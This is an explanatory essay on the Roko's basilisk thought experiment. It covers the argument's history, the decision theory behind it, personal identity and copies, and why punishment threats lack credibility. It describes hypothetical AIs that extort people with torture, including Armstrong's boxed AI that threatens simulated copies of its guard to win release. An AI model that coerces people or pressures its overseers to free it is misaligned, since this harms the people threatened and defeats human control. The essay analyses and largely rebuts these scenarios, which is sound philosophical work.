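# Objections to Roko's Basilisk: Punishing the Dead, the Cost of Punishment, and the Case for Rewards

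## Roko's argument and what it assumes

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people for not having helped to create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In outline, the argument is that a sufficiently powerful AI would have reason to punish those who knew it could exist and did not help create it, because people who foresee the punishment will help in order to escape it. The thought experiment is named after the legendary serpent that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument would supposedly put the hearer at risk.

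The standard objections are that the people the AI would supposedly punish may be long dead, that punishing them would use up resources without changing the past, that nobody would want to build such an AI, and that an AI that wanted help would do better to offer rewards. These objections apply to different steps of the argument, and some work against one version of it but not another.

### What Roko posted

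The post grew out of an argument Roko had made a day earlier, in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, that people who give heavily to the most efficient charities suffer for it socially. Markets reward people for producing what others want, but donors get no comparable reward. The billions of strangers who each benefit slightly from a large gift ignore the giver, while the giver's partner, friends and children lose a good deal and retaliate. Roko's example was someone important in the movement to reduce existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity) whose partner had pressed them to do less of this work.

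The follow-up appeared on 23 July under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Its central paragraph survives in quotations on the LessWrong wiki and in the RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk*. Roko wrote that if the arrival of superintelligence goes well, the resulting AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and who gave less than their entire disposable income to reducing them. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an action one may later have no reason to take. Fear of this punishment would make people give more, which would raise the chance of things going well. Roko guessed that the punishment might fall on "the least generous half" of the people then working on or donating to the problem, while everyone who had ignored it lived in plenty. People who had thought about the possibility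 of punishment would be even more likely to be punished. Roko called this unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

Roko's proposed way out was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate any winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality, so some version of the buyer wins. Roko thought the buyer would therefore have kept their side of the bargain for the price of the ticket.

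Some of these ideas predated Roko's post. Stuart Armstrong had written on the same site in March 2010 about acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the target predicts what the threatener will do, with no message or causal influence passing between them. According to the RationalWiki article, people at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation behind LessWrong, were discussing something like the basilisk by that July.

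The AI in Roko's post punishes people but is otherwise benevolent, and its victims are mostly people who were already giving to the cause and could have given more. In many retellings, the AI is malicious or its character does not matter, and it punishes anyone who had heard of it and did not help.

Retellings also tend to reverse the purpose of Roko's argument, which he meant as a reason not to build this kind of AI. According to LessWrong, he concluded that people should never build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's idealised values, and in the comments he asked for a design that could not use negative incentives on people reducing existential risk. The introduction to the RationalWiki article instead presents the basilisk as a reason to accept or fund such projects, although Roko's comment appears further down the same page.

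The mistake is an easy one, because both readings start from the same conditional: if people build an AI like this, it will punish those who did not help enough. Someone who adds that the AI is coming whatever anyone does has a reason to help. Someone who adds that such punishment is intolerable, and that the design is still open, has a reason to build something else. Roko thought the design was still open. (The lottery ticket fits a little awkwardly with this, since a donor needs it only if the punishing AI might arrive anyway.)

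Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments within four hours and banned the topic from LessWrong for about five years. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko's scenario was correct, but that some unknown variant might do harm and nobody would benefit from reading about it. The ban drew far more attention to the idea than the post had and kept LessWrong users from explaining what they thought of it.

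Most commenters on LessWrong had rejected Roko's argument. The most common complaint was that an AI that already existed would have no real reason to carry out a threat once the threat could no longer influence anyone. However, the RationalWiki article describes some commenters who believed that reading the post had put them in more danger, and Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had had nightmares about the idea. Outside writers who claimed that LessWrong users in general took the basilisk seriously had little evidence except the deletion of the post. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* disputes the majority view, but it still describes an apparent consensus on the site that extortion of this kind does not work on humans.

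### The ideas behind it

Roko combined a proposal about what an AI should want with some then-recent work on how an agent should decide.

The proposal was coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. People are unsure what they want, and their moral views improve over time, so any fixed list of goals given to a superintelligence would probably be wrong. Under CEV, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act on that. Yudkowsky later described the proposal as already obsolete in 2004, but people were still discussing it as a plan in 2010.

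CEV gives the AI in the argument its motive. More than 150,000 people die every day, and an AI able to prevent those deaths would do more good the sooner it arrived. If humanity's extrapolated wishes amount to maximising total welfare, the benefit of the AI arriving even a day earlier could outweigh a lot of suffering among donors. But the definition of CEV doesn't guarantee that they do. Humanity might, on reflection, want an AI that tortures nobody, and Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a CEV-based agent would never behave as Roko described.

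The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, is the simplest illustration of the work on decisions. In the version on the LessWrong wiki, both players get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($15 against $10, or $1 against $0). But if you play an exact copy of yourself, you will both make the same move, so you get $10 if you cooperate and $1 if you defect. Cooperating can also pay more when the copy is inexact. If the other player matches your move with probability $p$, cooperating pays $10p$ on average and defecting pays $p + 15(1-p)$, so cooperating pays more when $p$ is above 0.625. Some decision theorists conclude that one should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent. Caspar Oesterheld, who works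 out what this would imply for cooperation with distant civilisations, calls the idea superrationality, a term he takes from Douglas Hofstadter.

Newcomb's problem has a predictor in place of the copy. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing, and you may take both or only the opaque one. The predictor, which is almost never wrong, has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both gets you $1,000 more. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000. Taking only the opaque box has the higher average payoff at any accuracy above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance.

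Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best effects. Your move does not cause your copy's move or change what the predictor has already done, so a CDT agent treats both as fixed, defects against its copy, and takes both boxes. Under logical decision theories, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The copy runs the same procedure, and the predictor has in effect already consulted it, so the agent cooperates with its copy and takes one box.

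The two logical theories that mattered in 2010 were Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. An updateless agent picks the best policy, a rule set in advance for what to do in each situation, and then follows it. Neither theory had a complete formal statement. Timeless decision theory produces mutual cooperation only if both players use it and have common knowledge that they do (each knows that both use it, knows that the other knows this, and so on).

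Roko placed the two players at different times and had the later one threaten the earlier one. The LessWrong wiki illustrates this with Alice, who lives now, and Bob, an algorithm that will run after her decision. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that he will one day exist. It seems she has to pay, even though Bob has never communicated with her.

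Whether Alice has to send the money depends on how Bob makes decisions. If Bob follows CDT, then by the time he runs, the money has either arrived or not, and punishing Alice would be a waste. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he can reason that Alice was in effect running his decision procedure early when she modelled him accurately, so his decision to punish would determine what she foresaw.

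In terms of Newcomb's problem, Bob, the AI, chooses between the boxes, and Alice, the human, is the predictor. Her money corresponds to the million, and the trouble Bob would save by not punishing her corresponds to the extra thousand. Retellings often make the human the one who chooses, which hides the argument's demanding assumption that an ordinary person in 2010 can predict almost infallibly how a superintelligence that nobody has yet designed will behave.

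### The premises

Written out in full, the basilisk argument needs all of the following:

1. Such an AI will exist.
2. It can identify its targets and reach them, if necessary as copies (simulations or reconstructions of people made after their lives).
3. The targets can foresee what it will do.
4. Foreseeing it changes what they do, in the direction the AI wants.
5. The AI therefore has reason to follow through.
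6. The harm is worth it by the AI's own values.
7. No better incentive is available to the AI.

One objection to premise 1 is that nobody would want to build an AI that punishes. Roko agreed that nobody should, but he worried that people trying to build a benevolent AI would end up with one that punishes. The objection applies differently to retellings in which the AI is malicious, because its builders would have to either want a malicious AI or lose control of what they were making.

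Death is a problem for premise 2. According to the RationalWiki article, the AI in Roko's post simulates people to predict what they will do, then punishes the simulations for it. If a donor dies long before the AI exists, the prospect of punishment can influence them only if the AI can make an accurate copy of them and they care, while alive, what happens to that copy.

The objection that punishment changes nothing is aimed at premise 5, where the word "therefore" relies on an unstated decision theory. For a CDT agent, premise 5 does not follow from the two premises before it. Precommitment, which Roko invokes, does not solve this by itself, because people ordinarily precommit before the other side has acted, but this AI does not exist until after the donors have given or kept their money. Either the builders must install the disposition to punish, or the AI's decision theory must supply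 a reason for it.

What an AI would lose by punishing people is relevant to premise 6, and it depends greatly on the kind of AI. An AI indifferent to people would count only the computing power and energy used, while a benevolent one would also have to count its targets' suffering. Roko's original version, in which the AI is benevolent, is therefore harder to defend at this step than the malicious version, although only a benevolent AI has the daily death toll as a reason to hurry.

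The case for rewards is an objection to premise 7. If a promise of reward would bring in as much help as a threat and take no more resources to carry out, an AI that disliked causing suffering would not need the threat.

Popular discussion mostly ignores premises 3 and 4, though Yudkowsky directed much of his own criticism at them. He argued that no human knows enough about a future AI, and that a sensible target ignores blackmail. Premises 4 and 5 also depend on each other. The targets change their behaviour only if they expect the AI to carry out the threat, and the AI has reason to carry it out only if their behaviour depended on that expectation. A world in which people heed the threat and the AI carries it out is consistent, but so is one in which people ignore the threat and the AI does not carry it out. The argument needs a further reason to expect the first world.

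Some months after the post, Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas, and put the probability of the harm he feared at "1/500 type numbers". Spread evenly over seven premises, 1 in 500 means giving each about a 41% chance, given the ones before it, which sounds generous to the argument. The premises don't all have to be that likely, since someone who gave one premise a 1% chance and each of the others 90% would arrive at about 1 in 190, which is higher than Roko's figure. The RationalWiki article likens the basilisk to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous punishment is supposed to outweigh any ordinary loss. A person who reasons this way will get little relief from hearing that a premise is improbable. To reassure them, an objection has to show that a premise is false, or that giving in to the threat makes the punishment no less likely.

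## Whether the dead can be punished at all

People who say that an AI cannot punish someone who died before it existed could mean that nothing would be left to rebuild the target from, that a rebuilt target would be somebody else, or that nothing anyone does after a person's death can harm that person. These are separate claims, and if true they would rule out different kinds of punishment. For example, someone who is sure that no copy could be them may still mind what an AI would do to their grandchildren.

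### What is left to rebuild someone from

According to the RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk*, an accurate copy of a dead person would take an enormous amount of data that no longer exists, and an AI could not recover it without reversing entropy. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of matter would look the same from the outside. A person's memories depend on the detailed arrangement of their brain, and a vast number of different brains decay into much the same remains. To work out which brain it was, an AI would have to trace the decay backwards from the exact positions and motions of countless particles, and from heat that has since radiated into space. On the usual understanding of physics, that detail still exists, but nobody can collect the part that is leaving at the speed of light. Intelligence doesn't help much, because even a very intelligent AI could not tell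 apart two people who would have left the same traces.

That leaves records. A human brain has roughly $10^{14}$ synapses (connections between nerve cells), so storing just one bit about each would take $10^{14}$ bits. Even someone who wrote ten million words in their life would leave only about $5 \times 10^8$ bits of plain text, 200,000 times less.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the AI, because much of a brain's wiring is common to everyone or makes no difference to who a person is. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) thinks that a superintelligent AI might reconstruct much of a person from medical scans, genetic material, recordings, writings and other people's testimony, since human brains vary only within limits. But he is most hopeful about cases with extensive video and detailed brain images, which very few of the dead have left. Freezing the brain soon after death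 might preserve more, but nobody knows whether it preserves enough. According to *Roko's basilisk*, some LessWrong users have tried to work out how to erase the evidence of themselves so that no future AI could copy them, a sensible precaution if one accepts the rest of the argument.

How accurate a copy has to be depends on its purpose. To find out whether a target knew about the risk and how much they gave, the AI needs only forum posts and bank records, not a copy. To work out how the target would have responded to a threat, it needs a model that predicts their choices. To make the target fear for the copy, it needs a copy that the target, while alive, would have expected to be them, or near enough.

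In the version that RationalWiki describes, the same simulation is used to predict the person's behavior and then punished, which makes the last requirement look easier to meet than it is. A model can predict what a person will do without reproducing much of that person. If 90% of a group give nothing to a cause, a program that always guesses "nothing" is right 90% of the time, and nobody would worry about harming it.

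### How well current models imitate individuals

Researchers now build language-model simulations of particular people and compare them with the originals, which gives some evidence of how well records can reproduce a person. In the best-known attempt, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, gave a model the transcripts, and told it to imitate each person. The 2024 version of the study reported that the simulations matched people's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they took the survey again.

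A model can come close to a person's answers without any information about them, so a score of 85% does not mean that it has reproduced 85% of the person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the participants and their simulated twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between each participant's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale. The twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts about each person, and 0.734 when given no information about them. Random answers scored 0.629.

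The correlation between twins and people, which measures how well the model predicts who will answer higher than whom, averaged 0.197. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, so nearly all of the twins' accuracy came from predicting what people in general tend to say.

Park and colleagues report better results in the current version of their study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much later model, and gives it survey answers as well as the interview. The model picks the person's own answer on the General Social Survey 72.8% of the time. People repeat their own answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks, so the relative accuracy is now about 92%. Always choosing the most common answer matches 59.3% of the time, and a simulation with only demographic facts matches 60.4% of the time, so most of the improvement over guesswork comes from information about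 the individual.

Another of their results is less encouraging for an AI that wants to rebuild someone. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of the simulations that used only interviews fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Apparently it takes fairly little information to predict survey answers well, so good predictions are poor evidence that a simulation has captured the rest of the person.

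The simulations also did badly at predicting people's choices in five economic games played for real money, including a prisoner's dilemma. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as predicting the average player every time (0.28), while people's own choices shifted by 0.21 between sessions. The simulated players tended to maximise their earnings more than the real ones did. How someone acts when money is at stake is more or less what the AI in the basilisk argument needs to know.

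*Who are you?* (2026) describes an attempt to impersonate one person in live chat. The system looks up relevant old messages in that person's archive and combines them with an autobiography and profiles of their personality and writing style. The person is the paper's lead author, because it is impractical to collect such long records from anyone else. A superintelligence would presumably be better at collecting records and would learn more from them. These experiments suggest that predicting a person becomes possible long before rebuilding one, though they don't establish a limit on what a superintelligence could do.

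A commenter on the blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* argues that if Roko's AI could rebuild the dead accurately, it would have less reason to punish anyone, because it could also bring back the people who died waiting for it, and the delay would have harmed them much less. If it couldn't, it would be punishing a stranger who has the target's name. The commenter later noticed a gap in this argument, since the AI might be able to copy only people who are still alive or whose brains have been preserved. The deaths would then be real losses, but the AI could not punish a target who died before it arrived and whose brain was not preserved.

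There are other ways out of the dilemma. A donor who posted online for years has left far more records than most people who die on a given day, so an AI might be able to copy its targets and hardly anyone else. Roko's post was also about existential risk. If humanity dies out before the AI is built, nobody will be rebuilt, so even an AI that could bring back all the dead would have had a reason to want more donations. The dilemma works against versions that depend on the daily death toll, but less well against Roko's original version.

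### Whether the copy would be the target

Even if the AI makes an accurate copy of the target, the copy can suffer only if it is conscious. Some philosophers think that only biological systems can be conscious, which would mean that a simulation could not suffer, but Chalmers thinks that a good enough simulation would be conscious. If the copy is conscious, whether the target would be the one suffering depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

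On the psychological-continuity view, a person survives as long as their later mental states continue the earlier ones in the right way, through memory, intention and character. On the bodily view, which Chalmers calls biological, a person survives only if their brain or living body does. If the bodily view is right, a copy that an AI builds from records is a new person with someone else's memories, and torturing it would not be punishment. On the psychological view, the copy could be the person the AI means to punish, provided that reconstruction from records counts as the right kind of continuity.

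Philosophers are divided about personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 34% accepted or leaned toward a psychological view and 17% toward a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that makes a duplicate of the traveller out of new matter, and 38% leaned toward saying that the traveller survives and 31% that the traveller dies. Among those who held a psychological view, which suits the basilisk argument best, 67% leaned toward survival, but 22% still leaned toward death, even though a teletransporter works from a perfect scan.

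Chalmers gives an argument on each side of whether a copy of a person is that person, and is unsure which is right. Suppose that a computer scans Dave's brain without harming him and then runs a copy. We would naturally say that the biological man is still Dave and the copy is someone else. But then it is hard to see why the copy would have been Dave if the scan had killed him. Now suppose instead that surgeons replace Dave's brain with silicon circuits, 1% at a time, over 100 months. It is hard to name a month in which Dave stops existing, and if slow replacement preserves him, faster replacement probably does too, even replacing the whole brain at once. This second argument helps the AI less than it seems to, because the AI would build its copy from records some years after the donor died, with no series of intermediate stages connecting the two.

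Closest-continuer theories imply that the target's death makes it easier for the AI to punish them. On these theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. While the target is alive, that being is the target, so any copy is somebody else. Once the target has died, a good enough copy might be the closest continuer, and therefore the same person.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters. If surgeons moved the two halves of your brain into two bodies, and both people woke up remembering your life, they couldn't both be you, since they would be two different people. But it would be strange to think this was as bad as dying. On Parfit's view, you have reason to care instead about psychological connection, which can hold between you and more than one later person, and can be stronger or weaker. Someone who agrees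 with Parfit could accept that a copy would not be them and still dread what would happen to it. They would have less reason to dread it if an AI had pieced the copy together from old emails, because the connection would be weak.

For the threat to work, though, it matters less which view is true than what the target cares about, since targets decide what to do while they are alive. Say that the target's failure to help would raise the probability of punishment by $q$, that the punishment would do harm $H$ to the copy, and that the target gives the copy's welfare a weight $w$ compared with their own. They will pay a cost $c$ to avoid the punishment only if

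$$q \, w \, H > c$$

The AI can make up for a small $q$ by threatening something worse, but if $w$ is zero, the left side is zero however large $H$ is. An AI that can foresee the target's indifference therefore has nothing to gain from the threat.

Yudkowsky's view is close to $w = 1$. According to *Roko's basilisk*, he holds that another instance of you really is you, and that you should care about it as you care about yourself. The article notes that holding this view gives anyone who can copy you a lot of power over you. Even among LessWrong readers, who were more familiar with this view than most people, anxiety about the basilisk was uncommon. In a 2016 survey with 1,606 self-selected answers, 8.8% said they had felt some, 11.8% said they had but worried about everything, and 79.4% said they had not.

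A defender of the basilisk argument can reply that people care about others, not only themselves. Parents give up a great deal to protect a child, and a target might feel something similar about a being that shares all of their memories. Chalmers says a twin's survival might be some consolation to him if he died, so the prospect of the twin's torture would presumably cause him some distress.

The reply shows that $w$ doesn't have to be zero for people who reject Yudkowsky's view. But parents usually feel responsible for their children because they brought them into the world, whereas here the AI creates the copy, and does so only to hurt it. One commenter on *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* ranked their own clones below strangers and said the AI would do better to threaten friends and family. If the target cares about the copy only as another person, the AI doesn't need a copy and could threaten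 anyone the target loves. At a weight of 0.1, it would also have to inflict ten times as much harm for the same effect, which is a serious problem for an otherwise benevolent AI.

### Harming people who no longer exist

An AI that could not copy anyone could still act against the dead by disgracing their names, digging up their graves or taking property from their descendants. Philosophers have long asked whether such acts would harm the dead themselves, and Epicurus thought they would not. He argued in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that good and bad consist in sensation, and that death is nothing to us because it is not present while we exist, and once it is present we no longer exist.

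Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) argues that people can be harmed without experiencing the harm. If your friends betray you behind your back, that is bad for you even if you never find out. Nagel also describes an intelligent adult with a brain injury that leaves them in the state of a contented baby. The patient doesn't mind, but most people would say something terrible has happened to the adult.

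Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) treats harm as a setback to someone's interests, and some interests outlast the person who has them. A mother who wants her children to do well doesn't just want to believe that they are doing well. If someone ruins them the day after she dies, what she wanted has not happened.

This leaves the problem of who suffers the harm, and when, since the person is gone. George Pitcher answers in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (also 1984) that the victim is the person as they were while alive. If the world is going to end during the next American presidency, the current president is already the second-to-last one, although nobody knows it yet, and the later disaster doesn't change the past. In the same way, according to Pitcher, the ruin of the children after their mother's death makes it true that, while she was alive, one of her main hopes was going to fail.

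An Epicurean can reply that something can be true of you without being bad for you. Deterrence doesn't depend on settling this, because it only requires that living people care what happens after they die. In the *Annals*, Tacitus writes that under the emperor Tiberius, the state confiscated the estates of Romans condemned for treason and forbade their burial. Accused people who killed themselves before the verdict received burial, and their wills stood, which he calls a reward for haste. Many did this. Tacitus says they also feared the executioner, but he plainly thought that they gave up their last days, and any chance of acquittal, partly to secure burial for themselves and an inheritance for their heirs.

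An AI could therefore make a threat of this kind to people who had never thought about personal identity. It would need only records of who gave what, not copies of the people. But the accused Romans had seen an existing state punish others this way, while nobody has seen a future AI disgrace anyone. The threat is also much milder than the one in Roko's post. Many people would object to having their reputation damaged a century from now, but few would give up their entire disposable income to prevent it.

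### The target who might already be a copy

People who don't care what happens to their copies seem safe from a threat to torture those copies, unless they are copies themselves. In February 2010, a month before his post on acausal blackmail, Stuart Armstrong published a thought experiment called "The AI in a box boxes you". An AI confined to one computer tells its guard, Dave, that unless he releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him. It will put each copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes earlier and torture those that refuse to release it. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

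Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* provides the philosophical case for taking this seriously. Dr. Evil is in a base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and the duplicate's experiences match his at every moment. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates, but that doesn't protect him if he can't tell whether he is one. Elga concludes that he should give equal credence to being Dr. Evil and being the duplicate, and so should surrender.

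To argue for the equal split, Elga adds an irrelevant coin toss to a simpler case. Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will duplicate him and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. The person who wakes up could be Al after heads ($HA$), the duplicate after heads ($HD$), Al after tails ($TA$) or the duplicate after tails ($TD$). His credence in heads should be 10%. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the coin has no bearing on who he is. Elga also claims that it should be 10% if he learns only that either $HA$ or $TD$ is true. Using the same letters for the credences,

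$$\frac{HA}{HA + TA} = \frac{HA}{HA + TD} = 0.1$$

It follows that $TA = TD$. Tails has a total credence of 0.9, so each is 0.45, which makes $HA$ and $HD$ 0.05 each. The totals for Al and the duplicate are both 0.5.

The claim about $HA$ or $TD$ is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which only one person wakes up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. He argues that someone was going to wake up with these memories either way, so waking up is no evidence about the coin. A critic can answer that this assumes the conclusion, because if Al is entitled to trust his memory of being Al, then waking up is evidence for heads. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more broadly that principles like Elga's confuse risk with uncertainty by treating unknown odds as though they were known, and that they lead to incoherent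 views in some paradoxical cases.

Even if Elga is right, his principle covers much less than the basilisk argument needs. It applies only to people who exist in the same possible world. Elga calls it absurd to give equal credence to every situation that would feel the same, because you would then have to take even odds on being a brain in a vat. Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists, since the Force never sends false messages, but nobody has sent the targets of the basilisk a message of any kind. If you think there is a 1% chance that a future AI will run $N$ copies of you as you are now, your chance of being one of them is about $0.01 \times N/(N+1)$. That is 0.5% for one copy and just under 1% for a million, so the AI can't get past your initial doubt by running more copies. (This assumes that a hypothesis doesn't become more probable merely because it implies more copies of you, which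 some philosophers dispute.)

The copies' experience would also have to be indistinguishable from the original's at the moment of decision. This is the most demanding kind of reconstruction, and Armstrong's AI is poorly placed to achieve it because its only contact with Dave is through a text terminal. If it instead invented a person with false memories, that person would have no way of noticing, but their decisions would have little connection with the real Dave's, so the AI would learn nothing and gain nothing by threatening them.

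Elga was uncomfortable with one consequence of his view. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all with experiences like his, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Future AIs could compete in the same way. If one AI runs a million copies of you and punishes those who don't donate, while others run nine million and reward those who ignore threats, you are nine times as likely to be one of the nine million as one of the million. Nobody can currently estimate these numbers.

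Armstrong's argument can support a version of the basilisk in which the target may be a simulation, but it can't be used to defend Roko's own argument, which, according to *Roko's basilisk*, didn't rely on it.

### Targets who are still alive

Roko's argument relied less on copies than most retellings suggest, because the donors he described were alive. He wrote that the world after the AI's arrival might be "a living hell" for many "current existential risk reducers", so he seems to have expected them to live to see it. In the comments on *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, its author notes that copies are needed only if you die before the AI arrives, since otherwise it could torture you directly.

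Whether the targets will live that long depends on when the AI arrives. A donor who was 30 when Roko posted would be 50 in 2030. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Capability forecasts like this mean that most people who have heard of the basilisk could easily be alive when a superhuman AI exists, though they don't make it more likely that such an AI would punish people. Someone who thinks that such an AI is coming, and is 70% sure of living to see it, can use the objection from death to discount at most 30% of the threat.

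The objection is weak against Roko's original version if AI arrives soon, but much stronger against retellings set in a distant future, where the AI has to rebuild people from whatever records survive. The threat in those retellings fails completely against anyone who doesn't care about copies, unless the AI can threaten something else they value. A long delay also weakens the case for holding anyone responsible. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross, whom *Roko's basilisk* quotes, points out that if the AI develops by repeatedly improving a simpler program, people today will have had only a very indirect part in creating it. He compares punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do.

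## Why an AI would carry out the threat once it exists

The most common objection to the basilisk argument is that once the AI exists, it has no reason to punish a donor who could have helped, even if she is still alive and it knows exactly how little she gave, because punishing her cannot make it have existed sooner. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2014 Reddit comment that LessWrong reproduces, writing that an agent that follows through "just expends resources at no gain to itself". He noted that causal decision theory (CDT) makes the objection precise, since a later act cannot cause an earlier one, and that anyone who rejects CDT has some reason to doubt the objection.

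### One donor and one AI

Say that giving costs the donor 10 and that punishment would cost her 100. If she gives, the AI gains 1,000 from arriving sooner. Punishing her costs the AI 1, and it punishes only people who refused, so there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Donor | AI |
|---|---|---|
| She gives | −10 | 1,000 |
| She refuses and the AI spares her | 0 | 0 |
| She refuses and the AI punishes her | −100 | −1 |

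Game theorists solve games like this by backward induction, working out the last move first and then what the earlier player would do if she expected it. The AI moves last. If the donor has refused, the AI gets −1 for punishing her and 0 for sparing her, so it spares her. She can predict this, so she expects −10 for giving and 0 for refusing, and she refuses.

The AI ends up with 0. If the donor had been sure the AI would punish her, she would have given, and the AI would have had 1,000 without having to spend the 1 on punishment. The AI would benefit a great deal from her believing the threat, but it never benefits from carrying it out.

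Changing the numbers makes surprisingly little difference. A punishment a thousand times worse would frighten the donor more if she believed in it, but it gives the AI no new reason to inflict it. Making the punishment cheaper doesn't help either, unless the cost falls all the way to zero, and then the AI is merely indifferent. (The size of the cost matters more to other objections.)

This game has a second equilibrium, in which people heed the threat, since neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone. But game theorists usually rule it out, because it depends on the donor expecting the AI to punish her for refusing to donate, which it would have no reason to do once she had refused.

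Refusing is better for her even if she isn't certain of this, as long as she puts the chance of punishment below 10%. Roko later estimated that chance at about 1 in 500. At those odds, the expected harm from punishment is 0.2, so she should keep her money unless the punishment is more than 500 times as bad as giving.

### What punishing her could achieve

The objection that punishing the donor cannot undo their refusal would apply to every prison sentence, yet nobody thinks a court is irrational for jailing a burglar. To make the objection work, one has to ask whether any of the ordinary purposes of punishment gives the AI a reason to carry out the threat.

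Courts jail burglars partly to discourage other people from burglary. But the donor's offence was failing to help create the AI, and once the AI exists nobody, including her, can commit that offence, so the AI has no one left to deter. An AI that needed help to build a more powerful successor would be an exception, since it might want people to see what had happened to those who did not help the first time. However, such an AI could tell people what it wanted and what it would do if they refused. That would be ordinary extortion, and it would not depend on anyone in 2010 having imagined the AI.

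Prison also physically prevents a burglar from breaking into houses. Finkelstein's *Threats and Preemptive Practices* distinguishes harming someone to make a wrongful act impossible, such as killing an attacker in self-defense, from threatening harm to deter the act. An AI might have reason to restrain people who were trying to destroy it, to make that impossible. That reason would apply even to a saboteur who had once donated generously, but not to a harmless person who had never donated.

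Rehabilitation is an even weaker reason to punish. The donors in Roko's post already gave a lot, so an AI that wanted people to be more generous would have less need to reform them than almost anyone else.

That leaves retribution. Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer has a reason to punish them even if nothing good comes of it. If the AI valued the donor's suffering at more than 1, it would prefer punishing her to sparing her, and the threat would be credible without any commitment. The objection therefore fails against a vengeful AI.

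Roko's AI wasn't vengeful. It punished donors and spared people who had ignored the cause, and someone who punished people according to what they deserved would not choose those targets. Retribution fits the retellings with a malicious AI better, but that AI punishes people because it wants to, so the reasoning about incentives is no longer needed to explain the punishment.

### Committing to a threat

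People who make threats face the same problem, and the economist Schelling gave the classic account of it in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). With an ordinary threat, you only tell the other side what you would do anyway. Schelling was more interested in threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out "either before the event or after", such as a threat to ram a car that won't give way. The threatener benefits from making the threat, not from carrying it out, so they have to find a way to bind themselves in advance.

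One of his examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the buyer just says $16,000 is the limit, the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. Once the seller has seen the contract, they can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

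An AI could in principle do something similar. Suppose it deposits 2 with a third party and loses the deposit if it spares anyone who refused to give. If a potential donor refuses, the AI loses 2 by sparing her and 1 by punishing her, so it will punish her. If she knows about the deposit before she decides, she gives.

But the order of events is essential. In Schelling's examples, the threatener commits and the target finds out before choosing. The donor has made her choice before there is an AI to commit. If the AI makes the deposit on the day someone switches it on, it only leaves itself a choice between losing 1 and losing 2. A CDT agent would therefore not make the deposit. It might well rewrite itself to carry out threats in general, because that could help it in later dealings, but it would gain nothing by doing so for people who had already decided.

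The AI also cannot avoid this problem by finding undecided donors, because once it exists, no one is still deciding whether to help create it. Its reason to punish must therefore come from its builders or its decision theory.

Schelling also says that the best defence against a threat is to do the forbidden thing before the other side makes the threat, because the other side then has neither an incentive nor a commitment to retaliate. Being out of reach of messages can also work. People who refuse to help a future AI have both advantages without trying. Even a sincere threatener who was there from the start may not carry out the threat. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have sincerely made threats and then changed their minds when the time came to act.

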